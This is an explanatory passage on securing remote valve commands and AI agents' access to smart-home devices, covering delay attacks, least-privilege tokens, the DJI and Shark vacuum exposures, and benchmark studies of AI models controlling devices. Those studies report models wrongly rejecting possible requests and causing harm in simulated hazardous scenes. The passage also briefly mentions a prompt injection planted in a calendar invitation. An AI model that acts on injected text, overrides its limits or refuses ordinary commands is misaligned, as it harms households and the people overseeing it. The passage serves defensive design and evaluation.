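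The maximum duration guards against a stuck level sensor. The firmware needs its own upper limit in case the sender writes 500 instead of 5. If there is no target level, as with a garden sprinkler, the sender can replace "open for five minutes" with "open until 2:05". A second copy of the command then adds no water, and a copy that arrives at 2:20 does nothing.

A "close" command needs fewer checks. The firmware can accept it without a deadline, because an old "close" may interrupt a proper fill but would delay the household by only a few minutes. Whenever the firmware refuses a command, it should report the refusal and the reason, because an application that receives no reply is likely to send the command again.

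### When someone holds a command back on purpose

An attacker can also delay messages deliberately, without breaking any encryption. In 2022, Fu, Zeng and colleagues tested 50 popular smart-home devices and were able to delay messages to or from all of them (*IoT Phantom-Delay Attacks*). The attacker needs control of one device on the target's Wi-Fi network, such as a hacked camera or a hotel guest's laptop. That device tricks the router and the target into sending their traffic through it.

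The attack exploits a gap between two layers of the connection. TLS, the encryption layer, detects messages that have been changed, removed or reordered, but not delayed ones. TCP, the layer underneath, checks that data arrives, but its confirmations are not encrypted, so the attacker can forge them. While the forged confirmations make the connection appear normal to both ends, the attacker holds the encrypted messages, then releases them in their original order just before the device or the server would time out.

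The maximum delay varies by product. Fu and colleagues could hold back commands for 15 seconds on one smart plug, up to 58 seconds on a door lock, and up to 220 seconds on another plug. To check their measurements, they released each message two seconds before the predicted timeout. This triggered no timeouts, and the devices and servers accepted every late message. If the tank's valve tolerated the longest of these delays, holding back "close" at 800 litres would let in another 147 litres, enough to raise the water past the float switch but not to the brim.

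Delayed reports can do more damage than delayed commands, because the software decides using old information. With Apple's HomeKit, which ran through a speaker in the home, the researchers delayed a button's report by 24 minutes. In a test in a participant's home, they delayed a lock's "unlocked" message until after the door had closed. The automation was supposed to lock the door when it closed, but only if the lock was open. Because its record still showed the lock as locked, it did nothing, and the door stayed unlocked all day.

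Rejecting old messages can create a weakness. Amazon's Alexa discarded reports from a Ring alarm system that were more than 30 seconds late, without notifying anyone. By delaying a report, an attacker could prevent a rule from turning off a heater when the residents set the alarm and leave. So the tank's software should treat a late level reading as a fault to report, and stop filling the tank until a new reading arrives.

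Fu and colleagues proposed shorter timeouts and mandatory timestamps. Shorter timeouts require more keep-alive messages, which drain batteries and add traffic. The researchers cite a light bulb that checks its connection every two seconds or less and generates over 150 megabytes of traffic an hour. Timestamps reveal that a message was late but can't undo what happened in the meantime, such as a burglar walking through the unlocked door. Google, Ring and SimpliSafe acknowledged the problem and planned fixes, so the delays on their products may have changed.

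Four years later, researchers found the same weakness in a much more strictly regulated system. Germany requires many solar inverters, heat pumps and car chargers to receive control signals through a certified gateway in the building. In *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure*, Stoll, Pottkamp and colleagues (2026) placed an attacking computer between the gateway and the control centre in a laboratory. They held back a control signal for 47 hours and 59 minutes, and the device still acted on it. Three trials with each of two protocols gave the same result. The limit on the delay came from a rule that the gateway must renew its encrypted connection every 48 hours.

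One of the protocols was IEC 61850, an international standard for controlling equipment in electricity networks. Its command message contains a timestamp, but neither the standard nor the German specification for the control box requires the box to check it. An annex to the standard mentions this check as an option. A related security standard makes the receiver reject messages more than ten minutes old. The German specification requires manufacturers to build in this feature but does not require anyone to use it.

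These results show what the rules permit, and real attacks may be less severe. For the experiment, Stoll and colleagues switched off a manufacturer's own connection check that might have exposed the delay. An attacker would also need to be on the network route and know enough to recognise the right encrypted message. The analysis also found that schedules with a fixed start and duration were safe from long delays, because a five-minute schedule that arrives more than five minutes late has already expired. This supports putting the time limit in the command and having the device check it. One test device could not set its clock automatically, and the clock was off by about 6, 8 and 16 seconds at the end of three two-day trials, so a one-minute deadline leaves enough room for an ordinary clock.

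The same study gives another reason to be wary of MQTT's level 2. In the other protocol it analysed, which uses MQTT, a level 2 receiver acts on a command only after the sender's second message arrives. An attacker who holds back that message can therefore delay the command. If the MQTT session never expires, the protocol sets no limit on the delay, so a command delivered "exactly once" could still take effect a week late.

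For a household tank, a network outage is far more likely than an attacker to make a command arrive late. The deadline in the command protects against both.

### Select before operate

The German control box acts on a single message. Operators of electricity substations often use a two-step command instead, called select-before-operate, because closing the wrong circuit breaker can put a high voltage on a line where people are working. The control room sends a "select" message that names the breaker. The device checks that nobody else has selected the breaker, reserves it for that sender and replies. The control room then has a limited time, often some tens of seconds, to send "operate". After that, the reservation ends and the device refuses the command.

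The first step catches a wrong choice while it is still harmless and stops two operators from working the same breaker at once. The time limit makes it hard for an old command to take effect. Stoll and colleagues describe this mode but did not test it, because the German specification requires the single-step mode.

A version for the tank needs little extra code. The application sends a request to open the valve, and the firmware replies with the current level and a random number that is valid for ten seconds. The application must include that number in the actual command. In the example, the device is offline at 2:00, so the application gets no reply and never sends the second message. If the first message waits in a queue until 2:20, the reply gives the level as 850 litres, and the application can determine that the tank needs no water. An attacker can delay the second message by less than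 ten seconds before the number expires. The firmware times the ten seconds itself, so the device does not need the correct time of day.

The protection works only if the application waits for the reply and checks the level in it before sending the second message. The extra exchange takes perhaps a second on a good connection and much longer on a poor one, so "close" should remain a single message to avoid that delay when a pipe bursts.

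### Received, accepted, reported and measured

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out when the control system cut power to the valve's solenoid, which should have closed the valve. The operators concluded that the valve was shut, but the light showed only whether the solenoid had power, and the plant had no direct indicator of the valve's position. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, but the operators attributed the heat to a small leak they already knew about. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling water because they misjudged how much water the system held, and about half of the reactor core melted.

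A cloud platform's "succeeded" may be no better than that light. An application that asks whether a command worked can get four different answers, each with its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence for it | What may still be wrong at the tank |
|---|---|---|
| The device received the message | The device's confirmation of an AWS direct message | The firmware refuses the command, or crashes before it acts |
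| The device accepted the command | The status "in progress" in AWS Commands | The relay does not switch |
| The device reports success | The status "succeeded", or the reply to an Azure direct method | Grit holds the valve shut, or the water main is off |
| A sensor measured the effect | The water level rises as expected | The sensor is faulty, or the water comes from somewhere else |

A confirmation does not always mean that the device carried out the command. When an application publishes a command at MQTT quality-of-service level 1, the confirmation comes from the broker, so it does not show that the device received the command. Azure's feedback on a cloud-to-device message can read "Success" when the device has only saved the instruction for later, as Microsoft suggests for long tasks. An Azure direct method returns two codes. The outer code is 200 if the call worked, and the inner code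 is the status the firmware returns. A program that checks only the outer code can record a success when the firmware has reported a fault.

IEC 61850 makes a similar distinction. In its "normal security" mode, which the German control box uses, the device answers according to whether the command was valid. In "enhanced security" mode, the device also monitors the equipment's position after the command and sends another message when the movement succeeds or fails.

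The application can use the tank's level sensor to check whether the valve is open, provided it waits long enough between readings. Suppose the household never draws more than 15 litres a minute, so that an open valve raises the level by at least 25 litres a minute. If each reading may be wrong by five litres either way, the difference between two readings may be wrong by ten. With the valve shut, the readings can therefore show a rise of at most 10 litres. With the valve open, they must show a rise of at least 25*t* − 10 litres after *t* minutes, which exceeds 10 litres after 48 seconds. A check after 15 seconds would often be inconclusive, but after a full minute an open valve must show a rise of at least 15 litres.

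The same calculation works after a "close" command. If the readings rise by more than ten litres over the next minute, water is still coming in. That water may be coming from somebody's hose, so a flow meter on the inlet pipe shows more clearly whether the valve has closed. A switch that senses the position of the valve's plunger is faster than either method, but can't show whether the main is supplying water. The sensor used for the check should preferably not be the one that controls the filling, because if that sensor stuck, the controller and the check would both rely on the same wrong reading.

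The application also needs a rule for what to do when a check fails. If the level does not rise after "open", the application should send "close" and alert somebody, because repeated attempts to open a jammed valve may leave it stuck open. If the level keeps rising after "close", the application can safely repeat the command, but it should alert somebody at the same time. If the valve is physically stuck, repeating the command will not help, and a person will have to turn off the water by hand.

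## Giving people, programs and AI agents only the access they need

If each command carries a deadline and a number, the valve's firmware can refuse any that arrive late or twice, but it would still obey a new, well-formed command from a stranger. To prevent that, the platform has to establish who is connecting (authentication) and then decide what that device or program may do (authorisation). In 2026, security researchers found that two robot vacuum makers had implemented authentication but neglected authorisation.

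### A certificate and key for each device

The tank's controller presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key by signing data unique to that connection. The platform verifies the signature with the public key in the certificate. An eavesdropper who records the exchange can't reuse it, because the next connection uses different data.

Every device needs its own private key and certificate. If a manufacturer puts the same private key in 10,000 tanks, anyone who extracts it from one tank can impersonate all of them, and the platform can't shut out the impostor without cutting off every customer. With separate keys, the platform can revoke only the compromised tank's certificate.

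People do extract keys from devices. In Rogerson (2026), *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum*, a penetration tester explains that weak protection of the vacuum's start-up and debugging functions let an attacker extract its credentials. A secure chip makes this harder, but anyone who buys a device can work on it for as long as they like. A platform should therefore assume that attackers have some genuine certificates, and limit what each certificate can do.

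### Which topics each identity may use

Once the broker knows who has connected, it should compare each request to publish or subscribe with a policy. For the tank, the policy might be:

| Identity | May publish to | May subscribe to |
|---|---|---|
| Tank controller | tank-1/level, tank-1/valve/result | tank-1/valve/request |
| Filling program | tank-1/valve/request | tank-1/level, tank-1/valve/result |
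| Phone that only displays the level | Nothing | tank-1/level |

The controller doesn't have permission to publish to its own request topic, so a thief who steals its key can't send the valve a command through the broker. The thief could still publish a false level reading of 200 litres, which would cause the filling program to open the valve. Anyone who can publish sensor readings can therefore move the actuator indirectly, so the owner should grant that permission as sparingly as permission to send commands.

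MQTT subscriptions can contain wildcards. A subscription to "tank-1/#" covers every topic that begins with "tank-1/", and "#" alone covers almost everything on the broker. Wildcards are useful for a control-room display, but a broker without rules for each topic accepts "#" from any client that has logged in. On AWS, a manufacturer with 10,000 tanks can prevent this with a single policy. The policy contains a placeholder that the broker replaces with the connecting device's name, so each tank reaches only its own topics.

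### One token and 7,000 vacuums

Early in 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation 5 controller. According to DroneXL (2026), he used Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, to work out how DJI's app communicated with the company's servers. He then extracted his own vacuum's token, a piece of data that proves to the server that its holder may use the device. When he connected a program he had built, about 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded.

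Azdoufal's token was genuine and he had every right to use it, but DJI's MQTT broker did not check permissions by topic. Any logged-in client could therefore subscribe with a wildcard and receive messages from every device. His program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. He could watch live camera feeds, listen through microphones and see floor plans of strangers' homes. Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* recounts that he used the 14-digit serial number of a Verge journalist's vacuum to tell that it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80 per cent, and that he produced an accurate map of the house from another country.

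DJI's portable power stations, sold for home backup, used the same servers and also showed up. TechSpot put the total at more than 10,000 devices. Most accounts focus on what Azdoufal could see and hear, but DroneXL also describes him driving strangers' vacuums.

Azdoufal took his findings to The Verge. DJI said it had already found the problem in late January, and it issued automatic patches on 8 and 10 February. A spokesperson told The Verge that the fault was fixed, but shortly afterwards Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data. The first patch had not reached all of DJI's servers. At least one other weakness was still open on 17 February, and The Verge withheld the details because it was so serious. DJI later paid Azdoufal a $30,000 bounty, and TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum* links new privacy measures in the next model to the episode.

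DJI also said, correctly, that TLS encryption had always been in place, but TLS could not have fixed this problem. TLS encrypts a message between the vacuum and the broker, and again between the broker and each subscriber, but the broker itself holds the message in readable form. DJI's broker decrypted the strangers' messages and re-encrypted them for Azdoufal, so stronger TLS would not have stopped him from reading them. End-to-end encryption, in which only the vacuum and its owner's phone hold the keys, would have made the pictures unreadable to him, though he could still have seen which devices were active and when.

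Inspecting the device would not have revealed the fault either. DJI often cites independent audits that found no unexpected data transmission from its drones, but the missing check was on a server. The Romo also stored its room maps locally, but this did not protect the live data passing through the broker.

Five months later, a researcher who uses the name tokay0 disclosed a similar fault in Shark vacuums, and this one clearly let an attacker control them. Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* explains that anyone with the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to any other in the same AWS region. Each vacuum's device shadow had a field called "Exec_Command", and software on the vacuum ran any text under 1,000 bytes placed in that field as a command with full control of the machine.

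In 24 hours of watching one region, tokay0 counted 1,517,605 serial numbers, and 673,816 vacuums replied to a probe. He took over only machines he had bought himself. He told the manufacturer, SharkNinja, about the hole on 1 March, and it closed the hole on 20 July, a week after he published the method. A careless cloud policy exposes a whole fleet, but its owner can correct it for every device at once. SharkNinja needed no new firmware and only had to narrow the policy in its own AWS account.

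### How a user lends access to a program

Device certificates identify equipment. A householder who wants an outside service to fill the tank needs a way to give it some of their own authority without handing over a password. Most platforms use OAuth, an open standard for this. Fernandes, Rahmati and colleagues (2018), in *Decentralized Action Integrity for Trigger-Action IoT Platforms*, set out the usual sequence, which for the tank would go like this:

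1. The service's developer registers it with the tank's platform and receives an ID and a secret.
2. The householder clicks "connect". The service sends the householder's browser to the platform, along with the service's ID, a return address and a scope, which is the access it wants.
3. The householder logs in on the platform's own page and sees the scope. If they agree, the platform sends the browser to the return address with a short code.
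4. The service sends the code, its ID and its secret to the platform, and receives an access token to attach to every later request.

The service never receives the password, and the householder can cancel the token without changing the password. However, the token is normally a bearer token, so anyone who has a copy can use it.

The return address needs checking too. In 2016, Fernandes, Jung and Prakash showed why in *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications*, a study of Samsung's smart-home platform, SmartThings. They found a popular Android app with its ID and secret embedded in its code, where anyone could read them. An attacker could send a user a link to the real SmartThings login page with the return address changed to the attacker's own site. When the user logged in, SmartThings would send the code to the attacker, who would exchange it for a token. The researchers used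 such a token to add a PIN code to a door lock.

Home Assistant now blocks that route by requiring the return address to share a domain with the program's ID, according to Home Assistant's page on its MCP integration. It doesn't use the client secret. It also supports PKCE, an addition to OAuth in which the program generates a random secret for each login and has to present it with the code. A thief who intercepts only the code therefore can't use it.

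### Apps with more access than they need

OAuth carries whatever scope the platform defines, which may be far too wide. Fernandes, Jung and Prakash analysed the source code of 499 SmartThings apps, nearly all that were in the store in July 2015. SmartThings grouped device functions into 64 "capabilities", and an app had to request the ones it needed.

Of the apps studied, 276 (55 per cent) had access to functions within their requested capabilities that they never used. An app that locked the door automatically needed only the "lock" command, but the capability it requested also included "unlock". Locking and unlocking a door carry very different risks, as do turning an oven on and off.

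213 apps, or 43 per cent, also received whole capabilities that they did not use. Once a user let an app use a device for any purpose, SmartThings gave the app access to everything the device could do. An app that asked to read a door lock's battery level could also unlock the door and change the lock's PIN codes. Developers could not avoid this because the platform offered no narrower permission. Both figures are lower bounds, since the researchers counted an app as acceptable whenever they were unsure.

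Sixty-eight apps already relied on functions they had not requested. For example, one that woke people gently with light also changed the colour of the lamps. Excess permission does not mean that an app misused it, but this reliance made the flaw harder to fix, because a fix would have broken apps that people liked.

To test the danger, the researchers wrote a battery monitor that secretly sent new lock PINs to an attacker by text message. Of 22 SmartThings users they surveyed, more than 70 per cent were interested in installing a battery monitor and would have given it access to a door lock. Only 14 per cent recognised that it could steal PINs. The sample is small, but it suggests that a permission screen protects few people if the platform gives apps more access than the screen shows. The researchers reported the flaws in December 2015, but the following spring they could still steal and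 reprogram a lock's PIN, according to *'Smart home' security flaws found in popular system* (2016). Samsung has since retired the system these apps ran on.

The rule service IFTTT had the same problem on a larger scale, because it held tokens for the accounts of millions of people. *Decoupled-IFTTT* (Fernandes and Rahmati, 2017) found that 75 per cent of IFTTT's connections to other services used tokens with too much access. For example, IFTTT let users arm and disarm a MyFox home alarm, but its token could also turn on the heaters and stop the cameras recording. Its token for Particle, a maker of internet-connected microcontrollers, could replace a device's firmware, including any limits the firmware enforced.

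These tokens gave broad access partly for convenience. Users approved each service only once, so IFTTT had to request enough access to cover every rule they might write later. A separate approval for each rule would be safer, but people would soon stop reading the requests.

### Proving that something triggered the command

In their 2018 study, Fernandes and colleagues proposed a way round this, called Decentralized Action Integrity. They assumed that an attacker had taken over a rule service like IFTTT and held all its tokens, and asked how other parties could still make the service follow users' rules.

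In this design, the powerful token stays on the user's phone. When the user writes a rule, the phone uses that token to obtain narrower ones, each valid for one function with fixed parameters, and passes only those to the cloud. For the rule "if the tank is below 300 litres, open the valve for five minutes", the cloud gets one token to receive level readings and another that can only open that valve for five minutes.

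A thief could still use the second token when the tank is full, so the design also demands evidence. When the level drops, the online service behind the sensor signs a message with the reading, the time, the user's identity and a short lifetime. The rule service has to forward this message with its command. The online service behind the valve then checks the signature, confirms that the message is newer than the last one it accepted and still within its lifetime, and compares the user, the function and the parameters with the original rule. It can also test for itself that the reading is below 300. (The paper prints the lifetime check backwards, as TTL ≤ now − time, which would accept only expired messages.)

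In the researchers' tests, all this added less than 15 milliseconds to the time a rule took to run and reduced the number of rules the system could run per second by 2.5 per cent. The bigger drawback is that every participating service has to change its software.

The scheme has other limits. An attacker who takes over the rule service can't forge commands but can still block them, which is dangerous if the rule is to turn off the oven when the smoke alarm sounds. A stuck level sensor produces a false reading with a valid signature. The valve's online service makes the checks and the valve acts on its commands without checking them again, so a command that waits in a queue after the checks still needs its own deadline. The design also assumes that manufacturers' servers are secure, so it would not have helped the owners of Romo vacuums.

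Researchers have continued this work. *Walnut* (Schoettler, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule service that also keeps users' data confidential from the cloud it runs on. *Ruledger* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) is a more recent attempt to stop attackers from triggering false rules. Commercial services have changed less. Google and Home Assistant both give AI agents access through OAuth tokens, which contain no proof that anything triggered a command.

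The scheme also suits agents less well than rules. A rule has one trigger, which a sensor's service can sign, but an agent might fill the tank because its user mentioned that guests are coming, and no service can sign that. The owner can still attach a condition to the agent's token, such as requiring a signed reading below 300 litres, whatever the agent's reason for acting.

### A policy for the tank

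For an agent that may open one valve for up to five minutes and do nothing else, the whole policy fits in a few lines:

```
{
  "identity": "tank-agent",
  "device": "tank-1/valve",
  "command": "open",
  "max_minutes": 5,
  "anything_else": "refuse"
}
```

An ordinary MQTT broker can restrict access only by identity and topic, because it does not check what a message contains. One remedy is to create a topic called "tank-1/valve/open-briefly" and let the agent publish only there. The firmware opens the valve when it receives any message on that topic and closes it within five minutes, whatever number the message contains. Another remedy is to have a small program between the agent and the valve read each request and forward the acceptable ones under its own identity. The Device Context Protocol, a proposal for connecting AI models to devices, uses capability tokens for a similar purpose.

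Five minutes suits a fill that a person has approved, but two minutes would be safer for an agent acting alone.

The policy does not let the agent close the valve, since the firmware's timer does that. Most owners would add "close" anyway, because closing the valve can do little harm to this tank. The agent also cannot read the water level. That permission would help it make better decisions, but a record of water use also shows when the house is empty. The agent should not be able to update the firmware, issue tokens or edit the policy, since any of these would let it remove the other limits.

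### How Google and Home Assistant admit AI agents

In September 2026, Google opened early access to Home MCP only to US subscribers to its $20-a-month tier. According to *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026), a connected agent can access every device in the home and its history. Early testers had agents summarise camera footage and report how many loads of laundry the household did in a week. One suggested use is asking what the children did when they got home.

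Google's block on unlocking doors limits a particular command, a kind of control SmartThings lacked in 2015. But Google chose which command to block, and the block doesn't protect a household whose most dangerous device is a water valve or a heater. Google's setup guide also warns that, depending on the agent, connecting one "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour".

Setting up the connection is laborious because users have to do the developer's part of OAuth themselves, including creating a Google Cloud project, obtaining an ID and secret, and entering the correct return address. Google suggests asking the agent to do the configuration. This saves work, but it also lets the agent arrange its own access, so somebody should check the configuration before using it.

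Home Assistant gives the owner more choice. It groups its tools into sets, and the owner can select which sets an agent gets or make the connection read-only. The "Device control" set gives access only to devices that the owner has exposed to voice assistants. The "Home Assistant" set can read every device, log and history, and perform any action.

The default settings give much wider access. The main connection offers every set, including any that later add-ons bring, and requires an administrator's account. An agent's access can therefore grow when somebody installs an unrelated add-on. Each set also has a separate web address, where these options don't apply and access is never read-only, so ticking "read-only" does not restrict an agent that has been given the address for device control.

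For the tank, the owner could create an ordinary account for the agent, select only "Device control", and turn off the requirement for an administrator. Exposing the valve itself would let the agent leave it open, so it is better to expose a short Home Assistant script that opens the valve and closes it five minutes later. Voice assistants use the same list of exposed devices, so a visitor could fill the tank by asking one, and the agent could use anything already exposed for voice control. If the AI app runs in the cloud, the owner must also make Home Assistant reachable from the internet, which gives attackers another possible way in.

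### A separate identity and short-lived tokens

Giving an agent its own identity lets the owner set narrower limits on it and cancel its access separately. If the agent uses its owner's login instead, everything works immediately, but the agent has all the owner's permissions, and nobody can tell from the log whether the agent or the owner opened a valve. In an emergency, the owner can't cut off the agent without locking themselves out as well.

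Each agent's separate identity has to reach the platform with every command. If three agents use one MCP server that sends all their commands with a single credential, the platform treats them as one client with the combined permissions of all three. The server must then check which agent made each request and whether that agent is allowed to make it.

The door-lock attack of 2016 succeeded partly because an intermediary program passed on any command it received, including one to set a new PIN, even though its screen offered only "lock" and "unlock". SmartThings accepted the PIN command because the program had more access than it needed. An MCP server can avoid the same problem by offering narrow tools, such as one that can only open a single valve, instead of a general tool for performing "any action".

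Short-lived tokens limit the damage if somebody steals one. A thief who copies a 15-minute token from a log file has at most 15 minutes to use it. A thief who takes over the server where the agent's credentials are stored can keep renewing the token until somebody notices. Fernandes and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that such a thief has the token's lifetime plus however long news of the break-in takes to reach the services that issue tokens. If the news takes three hours, a thief with a 15-minute token has up to three and a quarter hours, far longer than the tank takes to overflow. Short lifetimes would have made no difference to the Romo fault, because Azdoufal was a legitimate customer and could have got a new token whenever he needed one.

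### Harmful commands that the policy allows

If the float switch has failed and the tank already holds 800 litres, an agent that sends "open for five minutes" twice spills 200 litres onto the floor. The platform is correct to accept both commands, because they come from the right agent, name the right valve and stay within the time limit.

This can happen without a stolen token. The agent may misread the level or follow a prompt injection, such as the one researchers planted in a calendar invitation. The platform receives the same valid credential in every case.

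Writing the tank's level limit and hourly limit into the policy would prevent this overflow. But the owner has to think of each condition in advance, and the platform needs a reading to test it against. For example, a plumber might have taken off the outlet pipe to replace it when the sensor shows an almost empty tank and a fill is overdue. The agent's command to fill the tank would meet every condition, and the water would run through the tank onto the floor.

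## How well AI models control devices, and how they fail

Researchers have studied both the mistakes that AI agents make by themselves and the ways a stranger can mislead them, mostly in simulated homes.

### Choosing the right command

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 13 language models on household requests in *HomeBench*. They built 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each and produced about 174,000 instructions, a tenth of which they kept for the test. To write the instructions, they took commands whose correct form they knew, such as setting a bedroom light to 50 per cent, and had an older model, GPT-3.5, phrase each one as a person might. Some instructions are impossible because the room lacks the device or the device lacks the function, and the correct response to those is an error message.

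For each request, the model received the state and functions of every device in the home and had to write the exact commands. OpenAI's o3-mini did best overall. With four worked examples in its prompt, it scored as follows:

| Type of request | For example | Requests o3-mini got entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| One device, possible | Dim the bedroom light | 83.8% |
| One device, impossible | Turn up an air purifier that the storeroom doesn't have | 88.4% |
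| Several devices, all possible | Dim the light and start the vacuum | 57.5% |
| Several devices, all impossible | Turn up the missing purifier and make the lamp play music | 64.0% |
| Several devices, some possible and some not | Dim the light and turn up the missing purifier | 38.5% |

The 38 per cent makes the model look worse than it is, because a single wrong command makes the whole request count as a failure. Li and colleagues also calculated an F1 score, which gives credit for each correct command. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the model's commands that were right and *R* is the share of the required commands that it sent. On the mixed requests, o3-mini's F1 was 85.6 per cent.

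One figure roughly follows from the other. A mixed request involves 6.2 devices on average. If a model has an independent 85.6 per cent chance of handling each one correctly, it will get the whole request right about 38 per cent of the time (0.856^6.2). F1 isn't exactly a success rate per device, so the match is partly luck, but o3-mini got roughly one command in seven wrong. An owner who asks for one thing at a time will see far fewer failed requests, but that error rate is still too high for a valve.

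Li and colleagues sorted the mistakes of another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, into kinds, and some failed requests contained more than one. The most common mistake, in 43 per cent of failed requests, was overlooking something in the list of devices, such as when GPT-4o sent a command to an air purifier that the storeroom did not have. In 28 per cent, it rejected something possible, such as dimming a light, because the light was off. In 34 per cent, it made mistakes of form, such as using quotation marks that the test did not expect. A real platform would probably reject a malformed command, which does no harm unless someone needed the device to act.

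Scores on impossible requests can also make a model look better than it is. To shorten the prompt, Li and colleagues tried giving one model only the rooms that a search had marked as relevant. For about three quarters of the single-device instructions, the search found nothing useful. The model then did worse on possible requests and better on impossible ones, presumably because a model that can't find a device reports an error whether or not the device exists.

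### Newer models, and homes where something has broken

In October 2026, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested six models on a random sample of 250 of the mixed requests (*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*). They tried each model in four ways. The first was a single attempt, and the second was a single attempt with a prompt that software had tuned on 441 examples. In the third, ReAct, the model acts, checks the result and chooses its next action. The fourth, Reflexion, adds notes the model writes for itself about what went wrong.

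They also wrote a test of their own for homes where something has already failed. Claude Opus 4.7 drafted its 50 cases and the researchers checked them by hand, keeping 25 for the test. The cases include power failures, cloud outages and sensors that disagree. All the scores below are F1, in per cent:

| Model | Mixed requests, single attempt | Mixed requests, tuned prompt | Mixed requests, ReAct | Failure recovery, single attempt | Failure recovery, ReAct |
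|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 86.3 | 89.9 | 88.0 | 47.0 | 48.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.7 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 43.2 | 42.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 86.2 | 86.2 | 85.3 | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.0 | 85.4 | 77.7 | 43.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 46.4 | 52.4 | 45.4 | 41.2 | 41.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34.3 | 37.7 | 27.7 | 41.2 | 37.6 |

The 89.9 should be compared with o3-mini's F1 of 85.6, not HomeBench's 38 per cent, and the new scores have a margin of error of up to six points. By the same arithmetic as before, an F1 of 89.9 would mean getting about half of the mixed requests entirely right, so it doesn't show that the problem is nearly solved. The best current models may well do better, because the researchers chose their models partly for low cost and none is among the strongest of late 2026.

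An agent's set-up affects its performance as much as the choice of model does. In HomeBench, DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 of 23 on the mixed requests when the prompt contained no worked examples and 78 when it did. An owner should therefore retest the agent after changing the prompt, just as after changing the model.

The failure-recovery scores are much lower and surprisingly similar. Gemma is 52 points behind gpt-oss on ordinary requests but only two points behind on failure recovery. Perhaps all six models are equally bad at it. Several responses to a power cut may also be reasonable when only one counts as correct in the test, which would lower every model's score.

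Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's results hardly support their conclusion that the looping methods help with failures. Averaged over the six models, a single attempt scored 43.4, ReAct 43.5 and Reflexion 42.3, and each individual score is uncertain by five to ten points either way. Their 25 test cases are too few to detect a difference that small. Until somebody runs a larger test, it would be unwise to rely on an agent to deal with a stuck level sensor.

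### AI in charge of real equipment

The same researchers connected an agent to a live Home Assistant system with some mock devices and some real ones, including a smart light. They left out any device that could do serious harm. The agent switched lights on and off in response to plain English requests and wrote working automations. When asked for information its access did not cover, the agent tried to get it with the tools it had, but failed.

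A small model can control simple devices reliably. In *AdaHome*, Lim, Li and Stein (2026) ran one on a home computer costing £200 to £300, and it got 86.7 per cent of direct commands right in a simulated home with 12 devices. Other designs using the same model did substantially worse. AdaHome uses ordinary software to check the commands the model generates against a list of devices and their functions, and returns invalid ones to the model for correction. If a request is vague, such as "I want to relax", the system shows the user its plan before acting.

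The best-known long trial of AI on real equipment took place in greenhouses. In a 2018 contest, Wageningen University in the Netherlands gave each of five teams a 96-square-metre compartment in which to grow cucumbers for four months. The teams' software remotely set targets for heating, ventilation, lighting and irrigation, and a conventional greenhouse computer on site operated the actuators. Growers ran another compartment by hand for comparison, and one of the five teams outperformed them. In later editions of the contest, teams grew tomatoes and lettuce.

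That result is encouraging, but each team had only one compartment, so luck could account for part of it. It also supports having software send setpoints while a local controller does the fast and risky part. A greenhouse also changes slowly enough for somebody to notice a mistake. The teams did not use language models that interpret requests and choose tools, so the contest is weak evidence about today's agents. However, researchers have since let a language model run laboratory heaters.

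Commercial assistants have had more trouble. Gemini for Home, Google's household assistant, had been struggling, and Google was rolling out a large update to it at the end of October 2026, according to Diaz (2026) in *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini*.

### Recognising a danger and acting on it

HomeBench penalizes a model no more for unlocking the wrong door than for dimming the wrong lamp. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures harm instead. Its test, LBJ-Bench, appeared in November 2026 and contains 91 hazardous and 12 safe household scenes for a simulated robot arm. In one scene, the arm is told to close a microwave, but a cat is sitting in the path of the door.

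Twelve vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, controlled the arm through tools such as "pick" and "place". None of the hazardous tasks has a safe way to finish, so the only right response is to refuse. The simulator recorded harm when the scene reached a dangerous state, for example a box of tissues resting on a lit burner. In a separate test, the researchers showed each model the same scenes and instructions and simply asked whether carrying them out would be risky. Eight of the twelve models scored as follows:

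| Model | Called the instruction risky when asked | Refused while controlling the arm | Failed for another reason | Caused harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 1.8% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 4.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 59.3% | 9.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 4.0% | 39.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 92.7% | 24.9% | 28.2% | 46.9% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 23.8% | 63.4% |
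| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.5% | 8.4% | 22.0% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 92.7% | 3.3% | 93.8% | 2.9% |

Ten of the twelve models called more than 87 per cent of the instructions risky when asked, but only two refused them in more than 70 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, recognised that closing the microwave near the cat was risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to avoid the cat, but the arm hit the cat.

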